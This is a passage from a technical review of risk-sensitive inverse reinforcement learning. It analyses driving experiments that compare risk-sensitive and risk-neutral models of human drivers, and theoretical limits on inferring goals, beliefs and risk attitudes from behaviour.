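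The same reversal can still occur when both options are uncertain. Suppose option A costs 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while option B costs 10 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. A has the lower mean cost, 4.4 against 5, but B has the milder worst case. If the driver uses CVaR and $\beta$ is 1, the model predicts that the driver chooses B 35 percent of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 99 percent at $\alpha = 0.4$, but only 73 percent at $\alpha = 0.1$. The preference for B weakens because an extremely cautious driver compares little more than the worst cases, 11 and 10, which are close.

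This prediction is defensible, since someone who looks only at the worst case has little reason to care which option they get. But it makes the driver's attitude to risk harder to estimate. The model predicts the same 73 percent at $\alpha = 0.65$ as at every $\alpha$ up to 0.1, so an observer who sees choices only from this situation could confuse a moderately cautious driver with one who considers only the worst case.

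## Two driving experiments that compared the models

The main tests of risk-sensitive IRL (RS-IRL) on people are two experiments in which ten participants followed an erratic simulated car. Majumdar and colleagues used a joystick game and estimated the envelopes by linear programming. Singh and colleagues used a more realistic driving simulator and maximum likelihood. Both compared the results with risk-neutral IRL (RN-IRL) on stretches of driving set aside for testing.

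### A joystick game

In the game, the participant controlled a car following a leader car that travelled at 20 metres per second. Every two seconds, the leader's setting was chosen at random from five options.

| Leader's setting | Probability |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.65 |
| 5 m/s faster | 0.025 |
| 7.5 m/s slower | 0.025 |
| Drifting to one side at 2.5 m/s | 0.2 |
| Drifting to the other side at 2.5 m/s | 0.1 |

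The participants' main task was to follow the leader as closely as possible without passing. The joystick set the follower's speed directly, up to 10 metres per second above or below normal. One bar on the screen showed a score based on the gap, and another counted down to the leader's next choice. Majumdar and colleagues described the five settings and warned of "significant penalties" for passing the leader, but didn't reveal the probabilities.

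The slower setting was the dangerous one because the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres every second until the follower responds. A driver who takes half a second loses almost 4 metres. This setting came up only once every 80 seconds on average.

Participant 1 dealt with this danger by dropping back shortly before each choice and catching up once the leader had made it, while Participant 8 stayed close throughout. Participant 1's strategy depends on the countdown, which real roads don't have. Majumdar and colleagues expect that cautious drivers without a countdown might keep a large, constant distance instead.

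Each participant practised for two minutes behind a steady leader and one minute behind the erratic one, then drove for a final two minutes. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the models to one of those final minutes and tested them on the other. The leader made 30 choices in each of those minutes.

The cost function had four features: the sideways offset, abrupt joystick movements, and separate penalties for lagging behind and for passing the leader. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the weights from the participants' reactions after each choice. They then estimated the envelope from whole two-second periods, each starting 0.3 seconds before a choice. For the risk-neutral predictions, they replaced the risk measure with the expected cost under the true probabilities. Because the weights came from the reactions alone, they could not be adjusted to make the risk-neutral model reproduce cautious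 behaviour.

The estimated envelopes matched the two styles of driving. Participant 1's envelope lay almost entirely in the region where the leader is likely to slow down, while participant 8's contained only distributions in which slowing down is very unlikely.

To measure the error in a two-second period, Majumdar and colleagues took the difference between the predicted and actual gap every tenth of a second, summed the squares, and took the square root. The table gives the average over the 30 test periods.

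| Participant | RS-IRL error | RN-IRL error | Reduction with RS-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 26% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 12% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | −15% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 | −107% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 32% |
| Mean | 5.85 | 5.96 | 2% |

For participant 1, the errors correspond to mispredicting the gap by roughly 1.5 metres at any moment with RS-IRL and 2 metres with RN-IRL. The risk-neutral model greatly underestimated the gap because it didn't predict that this driver would drop back. RS-IRL underestimated it slightly. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the participant had rarely seen the slower setting and may have imagined it was slower than it was.

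RS-IRL had the lower error for eight of the ten participants, though the difference was 5 percent or less for three of those eight. If the two models were equally good, RS-IRL would still have the lower error for at least eight of ten participants in about one experiment in 18. Sideways errors, where Majumdar and colleagues expected no effect of risk, averaged 2.8 with both models.

### The participant whose envelope was too large

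Including participant 9 removes almost all of RS-IRL's average gain. Without this participant, the mean error is 5.2 with RS-IRL and 6.0 with RN-IRL, a reduction of 13 percent. The estimated envelope for participant 9 filled almost the whole simplex, so RS-IRL predicted that the driver would prepare for the worst case before every choice. This participant's driving was not unusually hard to predict, since the RN-IRL error of 5.6 was close to the average.

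The linear-programming method starts from the whole simplex and removes the parts that a person's choices rule out, so it describes a person as extremely cautious if their choices rule out little. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the method may have needed more training data for this participant.

More data of the same kind might not help much. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attributes such oversized envelopes to redundant observations. If a driver keeps making similar choices in similar situations, each new cut falls in a part of the simplex that earlier cuts have already removed.

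Maximum likelihood is less prone to this problem because it compares envelopes by how well they predict the training choices. An envelope that predicts far too much caution has a low likelihood, even if no single choice rules it out.

### A driving simulator

Singh and colleagues replaced the joystick with a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake pedal, connected to the commercial simulator Vires VTD. The pedals changed the follower's acceleration, so its speed could no longer change instantly, and the driver had to steer to change lanes.

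Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated or decelerated (each with probability 0.3), or swapped lanes (with probability 0.1). It therefore decelerated about 12 times a minute on average, compared with less than once a minute in the joystick game. Participants had to stay behind the leader but as close to it as possible, both along the road and sideways. Again, nobody told them the probabilities.

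The researchers chose the cost function's six features by hand. Four of them mainly affect how a person drives along the road, and one of these four penalises large gaps. Chen and colleagues used four similar features in a later driving study: penalties for gaps that are too small, gaps that are too large, abrupt changes of control, and differences in speed. The envelope had eight adjustable limits.

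The risk-neutral benchmark used the true probabilities in place of the envelope. It estimated its own cost weights, which made the comparison fairer than in the joystick game. Both models looked ahead over two disturbances, the horizon at which the benchmark performed best.

Singh and colleagues fitted the models to about a minute of each person's driving and tested them on 51 further segments of 1.5 seconds. Both models give a probability to each trajectory in the library, so the researchers averaged the trajectories' errors, weighted by these probabilities. The table shows how much lower the average error was with RS-IRL, in percent.

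| Participant | Following distance | Relative speed along the road | Sideways position | Relative speed sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
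| 10 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

RS-IRL predicted the following distance better for all ten participants. If the models were equally good, this would happen about once in a thousand experiments. If we treat the ten people as a random sample of drivers, the 95 percent interval for the average improvement is about 6 to 15 percent. The smallest improvement was 2.6 percent, and no participant showed a failure like that of participant 9 in the joystick game.

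Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage of RS-IRL to the risk of the leader accelerating or decelerating, and they describe the two models as comparable in the sideways direction. The sideways results fit this explanation less well. The average improvement in sideways position was 11.0 percent, no smaller than the improvement in distance, although the sideways improvements were less consistent and the predictions for participant 9 got slightly worse.

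The sideways errors were small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, so an improvement of 11 percent is only 2 to 5 centimetres, which is one reason to give these percentages less weight. Still, something other than the fear of a rear-end collision seems to have contributed. The leader swapped lanes only one time in ten, and drivers may have weighted this event differently from its true probability. The extra limits on the envelope may also have made up for flaws in the model unrelated to risk.

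### A driver who expects braking

Singh and colleagues describe three participants in detail. Participant 1 stayed an average of about six car lengths, or 25 metres, behind the leader. In this driver's estimated envelope, the probability that the leader decelerates ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.3. The probability that it accelerates falls in a low, narrow range. RS-IRL predicted this driver better than risk-neutral IRL in almost every segment, by 22 percent on average.

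The advantage was clearest when the cars were less than four car lengths apart, so sudden braking by the leader could have caused a collision. The driver braked to widen the gap. RS-IRL had given this a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model spread its probability over many trajectories, including some that would have brought the cars closer together.

RS-IRL did markedly worse than the benchmark in four segments:

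- Once, the driver accelerated to catch up, and RS-IRL predicted weaker acceleration because it put so much weight on the leader slowing down.
- Twice, it predicted that the driver would brake about 1.5 seconds before the driver actually did.
- Near the end of the test, with the cars six car lengths apart, it predicted weaker braking than the driver's.

Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the envelope and expect more training data to narrow the range for deceleration. Chen and colleagues cite the premature braking predictions as another sign that the data had not refined the envelope enough.

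In all four segments, the cars were five or six car lengths apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that RS-IRL does worse than the risk-neutral model only when little is at stake. That would be valuable, because a robot that shares the road with people most needs good predictions when a crash is possible. However, this driver's average distance was six car lengths, so we would expect errors at five or six even if distance made no difference. The evidence for better predictions in dangerous moments is therefore mainly one well-chosen example. A stronger test would split all ten participants' errors by following distance, or by the time left before a collision at the current speeds.

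### A driver who brakes early

Participant 6 often braked before the leader did anything, apparently to keep a safe distance. RS-IRL predicted these manoeuvres more accurately than the risk-neutral model throughout the test, and its errors in distance and speed were 13 to 14 percent lower. Singh and colleagues call this driver ambiguity-averse because the estimated envelope contains a wide range of probabilities that the leader will accelerate. The probability of deceleration in the envelope is very low.

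This envelope is hard to reconcile with the driving. If the leader accelerates, the gap grows even if the follower doesn't brake, so a driver who worries about the leader accelerating should close up in advance. A driver who hardly expects the leader to slow down has little reason to brake early. Singh and colleagues say that ambiguity about acceleration led to the early braking, but they don't explain how.

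The cost weights for participant 6 also differed between the two models, so the costs and the envelope may have produced the early braking together. Several estimated numbers together can predict behaviour well even if none of them accurately describes what the person wants or believes. The better predictions for participant 6 are therefore evidence for the model as a whole, but much weaker evidence that this person was unsure how often the leader would accelerate.

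### A driver whom both models predict equally well

Participant 7 followed at about three car lengths, half the distance that participant 1 kept. The estimated envelope was small and not biased towards any manoeuvre. RS-IRL predicted distance 2.6 percent better than the risk-neutral model and relative speed 0.3 percent worse.

The theory predicts a tie for a risk-neutral driver. The tie is also some evidence against overfitting. With only a minute of data, the estimated envelope could easily have described caution that the driver didn't have, which would have made the predictions along the road worse. However, sideways predictions for the same driver improved by 12 percent in position and 13.7 percent in speed, which risk neutrality doesn't explain.

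Singh and colleagues report that the participants with the largest improvements along the road (1, 4, 6 and 10) were the more risk-averse or ambiguity-averse ones. This finding is of limited value because the evidence of their aversion comes largely from the same fitted model. A separate measure, such as each participant's choices between lotteries, could have confirmed that the model helps most with people who really are cautious.

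### Whose probabilities?

In both experiments, the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres, which the participants did not know. The comparison therefore tests both the assumption that people care only about the average cost and the assumption that they use the right probabilities to calculate it. If the risk-neutral model fails, either could be wrong.

For participant 1 in the simulator, for example, RS-IRL assumes that when deceleration has the highest cost of the possible events, the driver plans with the highest probability of it in the envelope, about 0.85. A risk-neutral driver who believed that the leader decelerates 85 percent of the time would plan the same way in those situations.

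Neither driving experiment included a risk-neutral model that estimated the driver's beliefs along with the costs, which would have been a fairer benchmark. Estimating the beliefs would have added only three parameters, because the four probabilities add up to 1. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a related method that explains apparently poor decisions by estimating a person's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world.

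It seems doubtful that drivers were so wrong about the probabilities. In the simulator, a participant saw about 40 manoeuvres a minute, of which usually 6 to 18 would be decelerations. A person who counted for a minute would therefore rarely conclude that the leader decelerates half the time or more.

But people don't usually learn probabilities by counting. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people learned the odds from experience. They chose as if rare events were rarer than they were, possibly because people rely on small samples, which often don't contain such events. They also gave extra weight to extreme outcomes, but this effect was considerably smaller.

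Deceleration was common in the simulator, but a driver may have overweighted it because it could lead to a collision. If so, Participant 1's envelope might reflect a vivid memory of near misses more than a dislike of risk.

In the joystick game, the two effects work against each other, because the leader's slowing down was both rare and dangerous. Almost half of the participants probably never saw it during their practice minute with the erratic leader. We would therefore expect participants to underweight it on average, as participant 8 appears to have done. Participant 1, however, took precautions before every choice, although the leader slowed down only one time in 40. Experience alone does not explain this well, but participants knew from the instructions that the leader could slow down, and some may have expected it often.

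The difference between a pessimistic belief and an aversion to risk may not matter for predicting the next few seconds of driving, but it matters for the claim that RS-IRL measures a person's attitude to risk, and for predicting what the person would do after learning the true probabilities.

Learning is a further difficulty. Chen and colleagues point out that the model assumes a fixed envelope, while people adjust their expectations as they watch the leader. Participants in their own simulator study also tended to change their driving style between runs to do better. If participants in the earlier experiments did the same, an envelope estimated from one stretch of driving would be partly out of date in the next. The estimated costs would also be out of date, which would usually add to the errors of both models.

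### More parameters, or more confidence

RS-IRL also has more free parameters with which to fit the data. In the simulator, the risk-neutral model had five, because its six cost weights sum to 1. RS-IRL added eight limits on the envelope, for a total of 13, all estimated from about 40 choices. Since RS-IRL contains the risk-neutral model as a special case, its best fit to the training data can hardly be worse.

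To guard against overfitting, the researchers tested the models on separate drives. Extra parameters that only capture chance features of the training minute make new predictions worse, but the new predictions of following distance were better for all ten participants. This is strong evidence that the envelope captures something stable about each driver. However, the test drives had the same leader, manoeuvres and probabilities as the training drives, so they don't show whether an envelope estimated behind this leader would help predict the same person's driving behind a calmer one or on a different road.

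These results also do not show that what stays stable is an attitude to risk. Extra parameters of any kind can improve predictions of new data if they make up for a flaw in the simpler model, such as a missing cost feature. To rule this out, the researchers could have given the risk-neutral model eight extra parameters of a different kind. Kwon and colleagues provide some independent support for the risk interpretation. Their model is based on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory that allows for both risk-averse and risk-seeking choices, and it predicted people's behaviour in a simulated driving task better than a noisy risk-neutral model did.

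Part of the improvement may come from more confident predictions. Suppose two models both assign the highest probability to the driver's actual trajectory, and the only alternative is wrong by 2 metres. The average error is 0.2 metres for a model that gives the actual trajectory a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 metres for one that gives it 0.6.

A model's confidence depends on the inverse temperature $\beta$ and on how much the assessed costs of the trajectories differ. Singh and colleagues do not report the $\beta$ they used. If it was fixed at the same value for both models, and the cost weights summed to 1 in both, the risk-neutral model could not become more confident by scaling up all its costs. RS-IRL could still become more confident by putting extra weight on dangerous events, which can increase the difference in assessed cost between safe and unsafe trajectories.

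In the earlier example of staying close or hanging back, with $\beta = 1$, the risk-neutral model assigns a probability of 0.73 to its preferred option, while a model with a weight of 0.3 on braking assigns 0.95 to the option it prefers. Estimating $\beta$ separately for each model and each driver would show how much of the improvement remains. Some probably would, because when the cars were close in participant 1's test drive, some of the trajectories to which the risk-neutral model assigned high probability went in the wrong direction, and concentrating more probability on them would not have corrected that.

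### Did the cost weights do the work?

Singh and colleagues compare the cost weights that the two models estimated for the first two drivers in their case studies. The comparison responds to a possible objection that a risk-neutral model can imitate caution by putting more weight on the costs of following too closely (cost shaping).

| Driver | Cost weights under the two models | Improvement in following distance |
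|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Extremely similar | 22.0% |
| Participant 6 | Different | 13.3% |

For participant 1, the improvement must come almost entirely from the envelope, because the costs hardly changed. The risk-neutral model's weights were fitted by maximum likelihood, so if a heavier penalty for short gaps had made the driving more probable, the fit should have included one. For participant 6, the better predictions required both a change in the costs and an envelope. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs is not enough to describe the different ways people respond to uncertainty.

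Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, for these drivers, reweighting the six features could not replace the envelope. The risk-neutral model could change the features' weights but not the features themselves. Its penalties had fixed shapes, so it could not, for example, make the penalty for a short gap rise more steeply as the cars came closer. It also had to use the true probabilities. A risk-neutral model with other features or with fitted beliefs might have come closer to replacing the envelope.

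## When a risk-neutral model fits just as well, and when it cannot

How well a risk-neutral model can reproduce a cautious driver's behaviour depends on which situations the observer sees. In some situations, risk-neutral and risk-averse models make nearly the same predictions, however cautious the driver is.

### How far apart the two models can be

The representation theorem for coherent risk measures limits how much a risk-averse person's assessment can exceed the expected cost:

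$$\rho(Z) - \mathbb{E}_p[Z] \;\le\; \max_{q \in P}\, \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \times (\max Z - \min Z).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. The bound holds because $\rho(Z)$ is the expected cost under some distribution $q$ in the envelope. Changing $p$ into $q$ moves a total probability of $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ between outcomes, and each unit moved raises the expected cost by at most the difference in cost between the best and worst outcomes.

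In the running example, the envelope of a driver who uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.456$ allows weights on braking from 0 to 0.219. The true probability is 0.1, so the largest distance from it is 0.119. The cost of staying close is either 0 or 20, so the bound is 2.39. The driver assesses this cost at 4.39, which exceeds the average of 2 by exactly the bound.

Now suppose that hanging back still costs 3, but the cost of staying close when the car ahead brakes varies. With $\beta = 1$, the models predict the following:

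| Cost if the car ahead brakes | Largest possible excess over the average | Hangs back, risk-neutral | Hangs back, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 2.39 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

When only a scratch is at stake, an observer would need thousands of choices to tell the models apart, which is why potential catastrophes matter so much for the comparison. But the last row shows that a large range of outcomes isn't enough. If the penalty for a crash is 100, even a risk-neutral driver hangs back, because the penalty for the precaution is so small. The better option differs between the models only when the precaution's penalty is between 0.1 and 0.219 times the crash's. That range is 2 to 4.39 for a crash penalty of 20, and 10 to 21.9 for a penalty of 100. The most informative situations therefore combine a severe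 possible outcome with a precaution that also has a large penalty.

### Three explanations of the same ten choices

Inside the window, a risk-neutral model with the right costs and probabilities fails. It can still succeed if the observer lets it change one of them. Three different drivers would hang back 80 percent of the time in the running example:

- a risk-averse driver, who uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.456$ and so gives braking a weight of 0.219
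- a crash-hating driver, who is risk-neutral but for whom a crash costs 43.9
- a mistaken driver, who is risk-neutral and believes that the car ahead brakes with probability 0.219.

Staying close has a value of 4.39 under all three explanations. The ten observed choices have a log-likelihood of −5.00 under each, and a million more choices of the same kind would not help us tell which explanation is correct.

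Other kinds of choices do distinguish a risk-averse driver from a risk-neutral one with an inflated crash cost. As in the earlier swerving example, the two behave differently when an impact is unavoidable. If the driver must either hit the car ahead, at a cost of 20, or swerve onto the verge, at a cost of 25, the risk-averse driver hits the car and only the driver with the inflated crash cost swerves.

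The observer can separate the other two by reversing the roles of the events. The driver now chooses between a sure cost of 19 and a gamble that costs 20 if the car ahead drives on and nothing if it brakes. The mistaken driver thinks the car will drive on with probability 0.781, so this driver assesses the gamble at 15.6 and takes it. For the risk-averse driver, the car now drives on in all of the worst 45.6 percent of cases, so this driver assesses the gamble at 20 and prefers the sure cost.

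| Probability, with $\beta = 1$ | Risk-averse | Crash-hating | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs back in the running example | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swerves to avoid a certain impact | 0.007 | above 0.999 | 0.007 |
| Takes the sure cost of 19 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

A single choice about the certain impact is nearly enough to tell whether the driver is risk-averse or has mistaken beliefs. The gamble requires slightly more choices, but if the driver is risk-averse, each one multiplies the odds against the mistaken-belief model by about 7 on average.

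The gamble distinguishes a risk-averse driver from a mistaken one by the same logic as Ellsberg's urns. A mistaken driver uses one distribution for every decision, while a risk-averse driver gives extra weight to whichever event is worse at the time. No single distribution can give extra weight to both braking and driving on.

The right sure cost depends on the envelope. If the driver's weight on braking ran from 0.1 to 0.219 instead of from 0 to 0.219, the driver would assess the gamble at 18 and, like the mistaken driver, take it. A sure cost of 17 would distinguish the two drivers. An observer who doesn't know the envelope has to search for the right sure cost, which is a problem of adaptive question design.

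Another possible test is to tell the driver the true probability. A driver who was mistaken about it and believes the information will begin staying close, while one who dislikes the risk itself will continue to hang back. But a driver who hung back because the odds were unknown may also begin staying close, so the test can separate aversion to known risks from the other two explanations but can't distinguish a wrong belief from aversion to ambiguity.

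### How long a higher crash cost can stand in for risk aversion

Cost shaping is a better imitation than the certain impact suggests. Suppose the observer varies the probability that the car ahead brakes, and the driver knows it each time:

| Probability of braking | Staying close, risk-averse driver | Staying close, crash-hating driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
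| 0.456 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 43.9 |

The two columns match exactly until the probability reaches $\alpha$. When the total probability of the costly outcomes is below $\alpha$, they all fall within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and the other cases in that fraction have zero cost. CVaR then equals the expected cost divided by $\alpha$. Multiplying the cost of a crash by $1/\alpha$, here 2.19, has the same effect.

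An analyst who studies only rare crashes can therefore replace CVaR with a higher crash cost and fit the behaviour just as well. The replacement fails when a crash becomes likely, or when the safe alternative also has uncertain costs that the analyst hasn't scaled up. Other envelopes are harder to imitate. A driver who averages the expected cost and the worst case assesses a 1 percent chance of a cost of 20 at 10.1 and a 10 percent chance at 11. A risk-neutral driver would need a crash cost of 1,010 to match the first assessment and 110 to match the second.

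### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

So far the analyst could change only one number. If the analyst can set every cost freely, a risk-neutral model can fit any memoryless behaviour in a single environment. Rawat and Rust do this by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. The corresponding costs are 0.22 for hanging back and 1.61 for staying close, and with $\beta = 1$ the model predicts that the driver hangs back exactly 80 percent of the time. But because these costs don't include a crash, the model makes the same prediction on a road where the car ahead never brakes.

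The recipe also works for people who plan ahead, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, an ambiguity unrelated to risk. For example, if a driver pays a fee to enter a motorway and gets the same amount back on leaving, every complete trip costs what it did before, so the fee changes no decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that, if the next-state probabilities are known and people follow the Boltzmann model, two rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ only by terms of this kind, which depend on the state before and after each action. More data from the same environment can't remove the ambiguity. In the log-frequency recipe, the added terms are the values of future states, so the estimated reward depends on the next-state probabilities of the environment that produced the data.

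Beliefs add many more unknowns. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor of a problem with ten states and two actions, while the observed behaviour supplies only 10. To deal with this, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The driving experiments used this assumption for RN-IRL. Researchers can instead study tasks with a known reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so their choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances.

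A learner that ignores a person's mistaken beliefs can infer the wrong goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that the left edge is itself valuable.

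Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what comes next, so that wrong beliefs are reflected in the estimate and not in the recovered reward. They prove that the recovered reward ranks uncertain futures as the person does, even if the person's estimates are inaccurate. The proof assumes that the person ranks those futures by expected reward. It therefore shows that the method separates goals from beliefs for a risk-neutral person, but not whether the method would attribute a risk-averse person's caution to goals or to beliefs.

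### What no reward function can imitate

Skalse and Abate (2024) establish a precise limit on cost shaping in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward, the kind used in most IRL, depends only on the current state and action. They first note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. They consider this too weak a test because algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex tasks, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

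They then prove that no second reward function can have totals equal to a curved utility of the first one's totals. If one did, a risk-neutral learner using it would behave as if it were risk-averse. When two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order by discounted total, one total must be a straight-line function of the other. An increasing utility preserves the order, so it must be a straight line, which implies risk neutrality. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists normally use. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.

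Suppose there is no discounting, a person's disutility is the square of the total cost, and each of two possible scrapes costs 1. One scrape has a disutility of 1 and two have a disutility of 4, so the second scrape adds 3. But a Markovian cost must assign the same value to a scrape whether or not it is the first.

There is an exception when the state records the past, for example if the first scrape leaves a visible dent. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where every state has only one history, a reward function can reproduce any transformation of the total. The analyst would need to know the environment in detail to write that reward function, and it would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

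These results affect the two kinds of risk-sensitive IRL differently. Lazzati and Metelli's demonstrators act on what they have earned so far, and a risk-neutral model whose policy depends only on the present state can't reproduce that. Singh and colleagues' drivers use a nested risk measure and replan from the current situation, so their behaviour is memoryless. In any one environment, some risk-neutral driver would behave the same way. In practice, the risk-neutral model fails to match them because the analyst restricts the costs to a few features with fixed shapes.

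### How many environments are enough

Lazzati and Metelli study how much an observer can learn about a person's utility when the reward is already known. Without randomness, the observer can learn nothing about the utility, as their earlier result implies. With randomness but only one environment, the observer can usually narrow the utility down to a set of possibilities.

Consider the case of a driver who minimises average disutility, measured on a scale where costs of 0 and 20 have disutilities of 0 and 20. If the driver never lapses and always hangs back in the running example, a cost of 3 has a disutility of at most 2. These choices give no information about the disutility of a cost of 10, which could be 3 or 15. Faced with a choice between a certain cost of 10 and an even chance of 20 or nothing, which has an average disutility of 10, the driver would accept the certain cost if its disutility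 were 3 and gamble if it were 15.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of ambiguity can spoil each of the main uses of an estimated utility:

- Prediction: two utilities that explain the same behaviour may have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities or the rewards change.
- Imitation: a policy that is almost optimal under one utility may fall short by at least 1 under another, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps.
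- Evaluation: two such utilities may differ by 1 in the value they give to the same policy.

The imitation and evaluation results apply even if the environment stays the same. But they are existence proofs, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Observing the driver in more environments narrows the range of utilities that fit. If the driver stays close when the probability of braking falls to 0.05, the disutility of a cost of 3 must be at least 1, so it lies between 1 and 2. A further choice at 0.075 would halve that range. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the observer can identify the utility uniquely from the optimal policies under every possible set of probabilities and rewards, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody can collect that much data, but the theorem shows that the remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of variety in the environments, not from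 the model. They assume that the reward is known, and call learning the reward and the utility together the most challenging version of the problem. Singh and colleagues try the equivalent, learning costs and an envelope together.

A more cautious approach is to estimate a set of possible rewards instead of a single one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) state in advance how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum and keep every reward consistent with those limits. The set can only shrink as they add demonstrators. They work with risk-neutral rewards, but the idea extends to risk-averse demonstrators. If the observer assumes that a driver who always hangs back is risk-neutral and makes no mistakes, the penalty for a crash must be at least 30. If the driver may fall short by 1, the penalty must be at least 20,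 which keeps the true value in the set. The wider set is less useful for prediction, but it keeps the observer from mistaking caution for a strong dislike of crashes.

### Can behaviour separate goals from caution at all?

Observing people in more environments solves the problem only because the observer already assumes how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. In these terms, RS-IRL puts caution in the planner, whereas cost shaping puts it in the reward.

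If the planner can be anything, every reward is compatible with every behaviour. Take a driver who always hangs back. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions include these three accounts:

- The driver wants nothing and hangs back regardless.
- The driver's only goal is to do exactly what the driver does, and the driver achieves it.
- The driver's only goal is to avoid doing this, and the driver always picks the worst option available.

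Seeing the driver on other roads doesn't help, because each account can be extended to fit the new behaviour. A machine trying to serve this driver could not rule out any reward. Whatever it did, under some reward compatible with the driver's behaviour, it would fall short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with this ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. The three accounts are little longer than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account is likely to be longer because it must also specify which of the person's habits are biases. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and is systematically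 bad at pursuing them. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, such as a judgement about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply.

The part of the argument about simplicity is open to dispute. If people's brains do work by pursuing goals, a sensible account of their behaviour may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The same reasoning would also seem to count against looking for physical laws, which physicists don't accept, because we could describe the history of the universe as a set of laws that do nothing, applied to a starting point that already lists every event.

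*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers the comparison with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Preferences are different, because a machine acts on them. A driver who fears crashes behaves identically to one who wants crashes but is hopeless at causing them, yet a machine that gave each driver what they wanted would do opposite things. This answer doesn't show that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, so that part of the dispute remains unresolved.

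For RS-IRL, the theorem is mainly a reminder of what the method assumes. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the driver who picks the worst option, and restricting the planner to coherent risk measures excludes many others. These assumptions are reasonable, but the driving data can't confirm them.

Another response is to learn the planner from people whose goals the observer knows. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this option, along with assuming that people are close to noisily rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines whether a learner can infer people's biases from data. For attitudes to risk, this would mean estimating the envelope from bets with known payoffs, then using it to infer the cost function for driving. This adds the assumption that the person is equally cautious in both tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns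 that inferred rewards can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed planner, even when the general type of planner is right.

Biases can also make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing a path near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward is larger. The observer benefits only if they know that the person is an optimist.

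### Comparing the models on data

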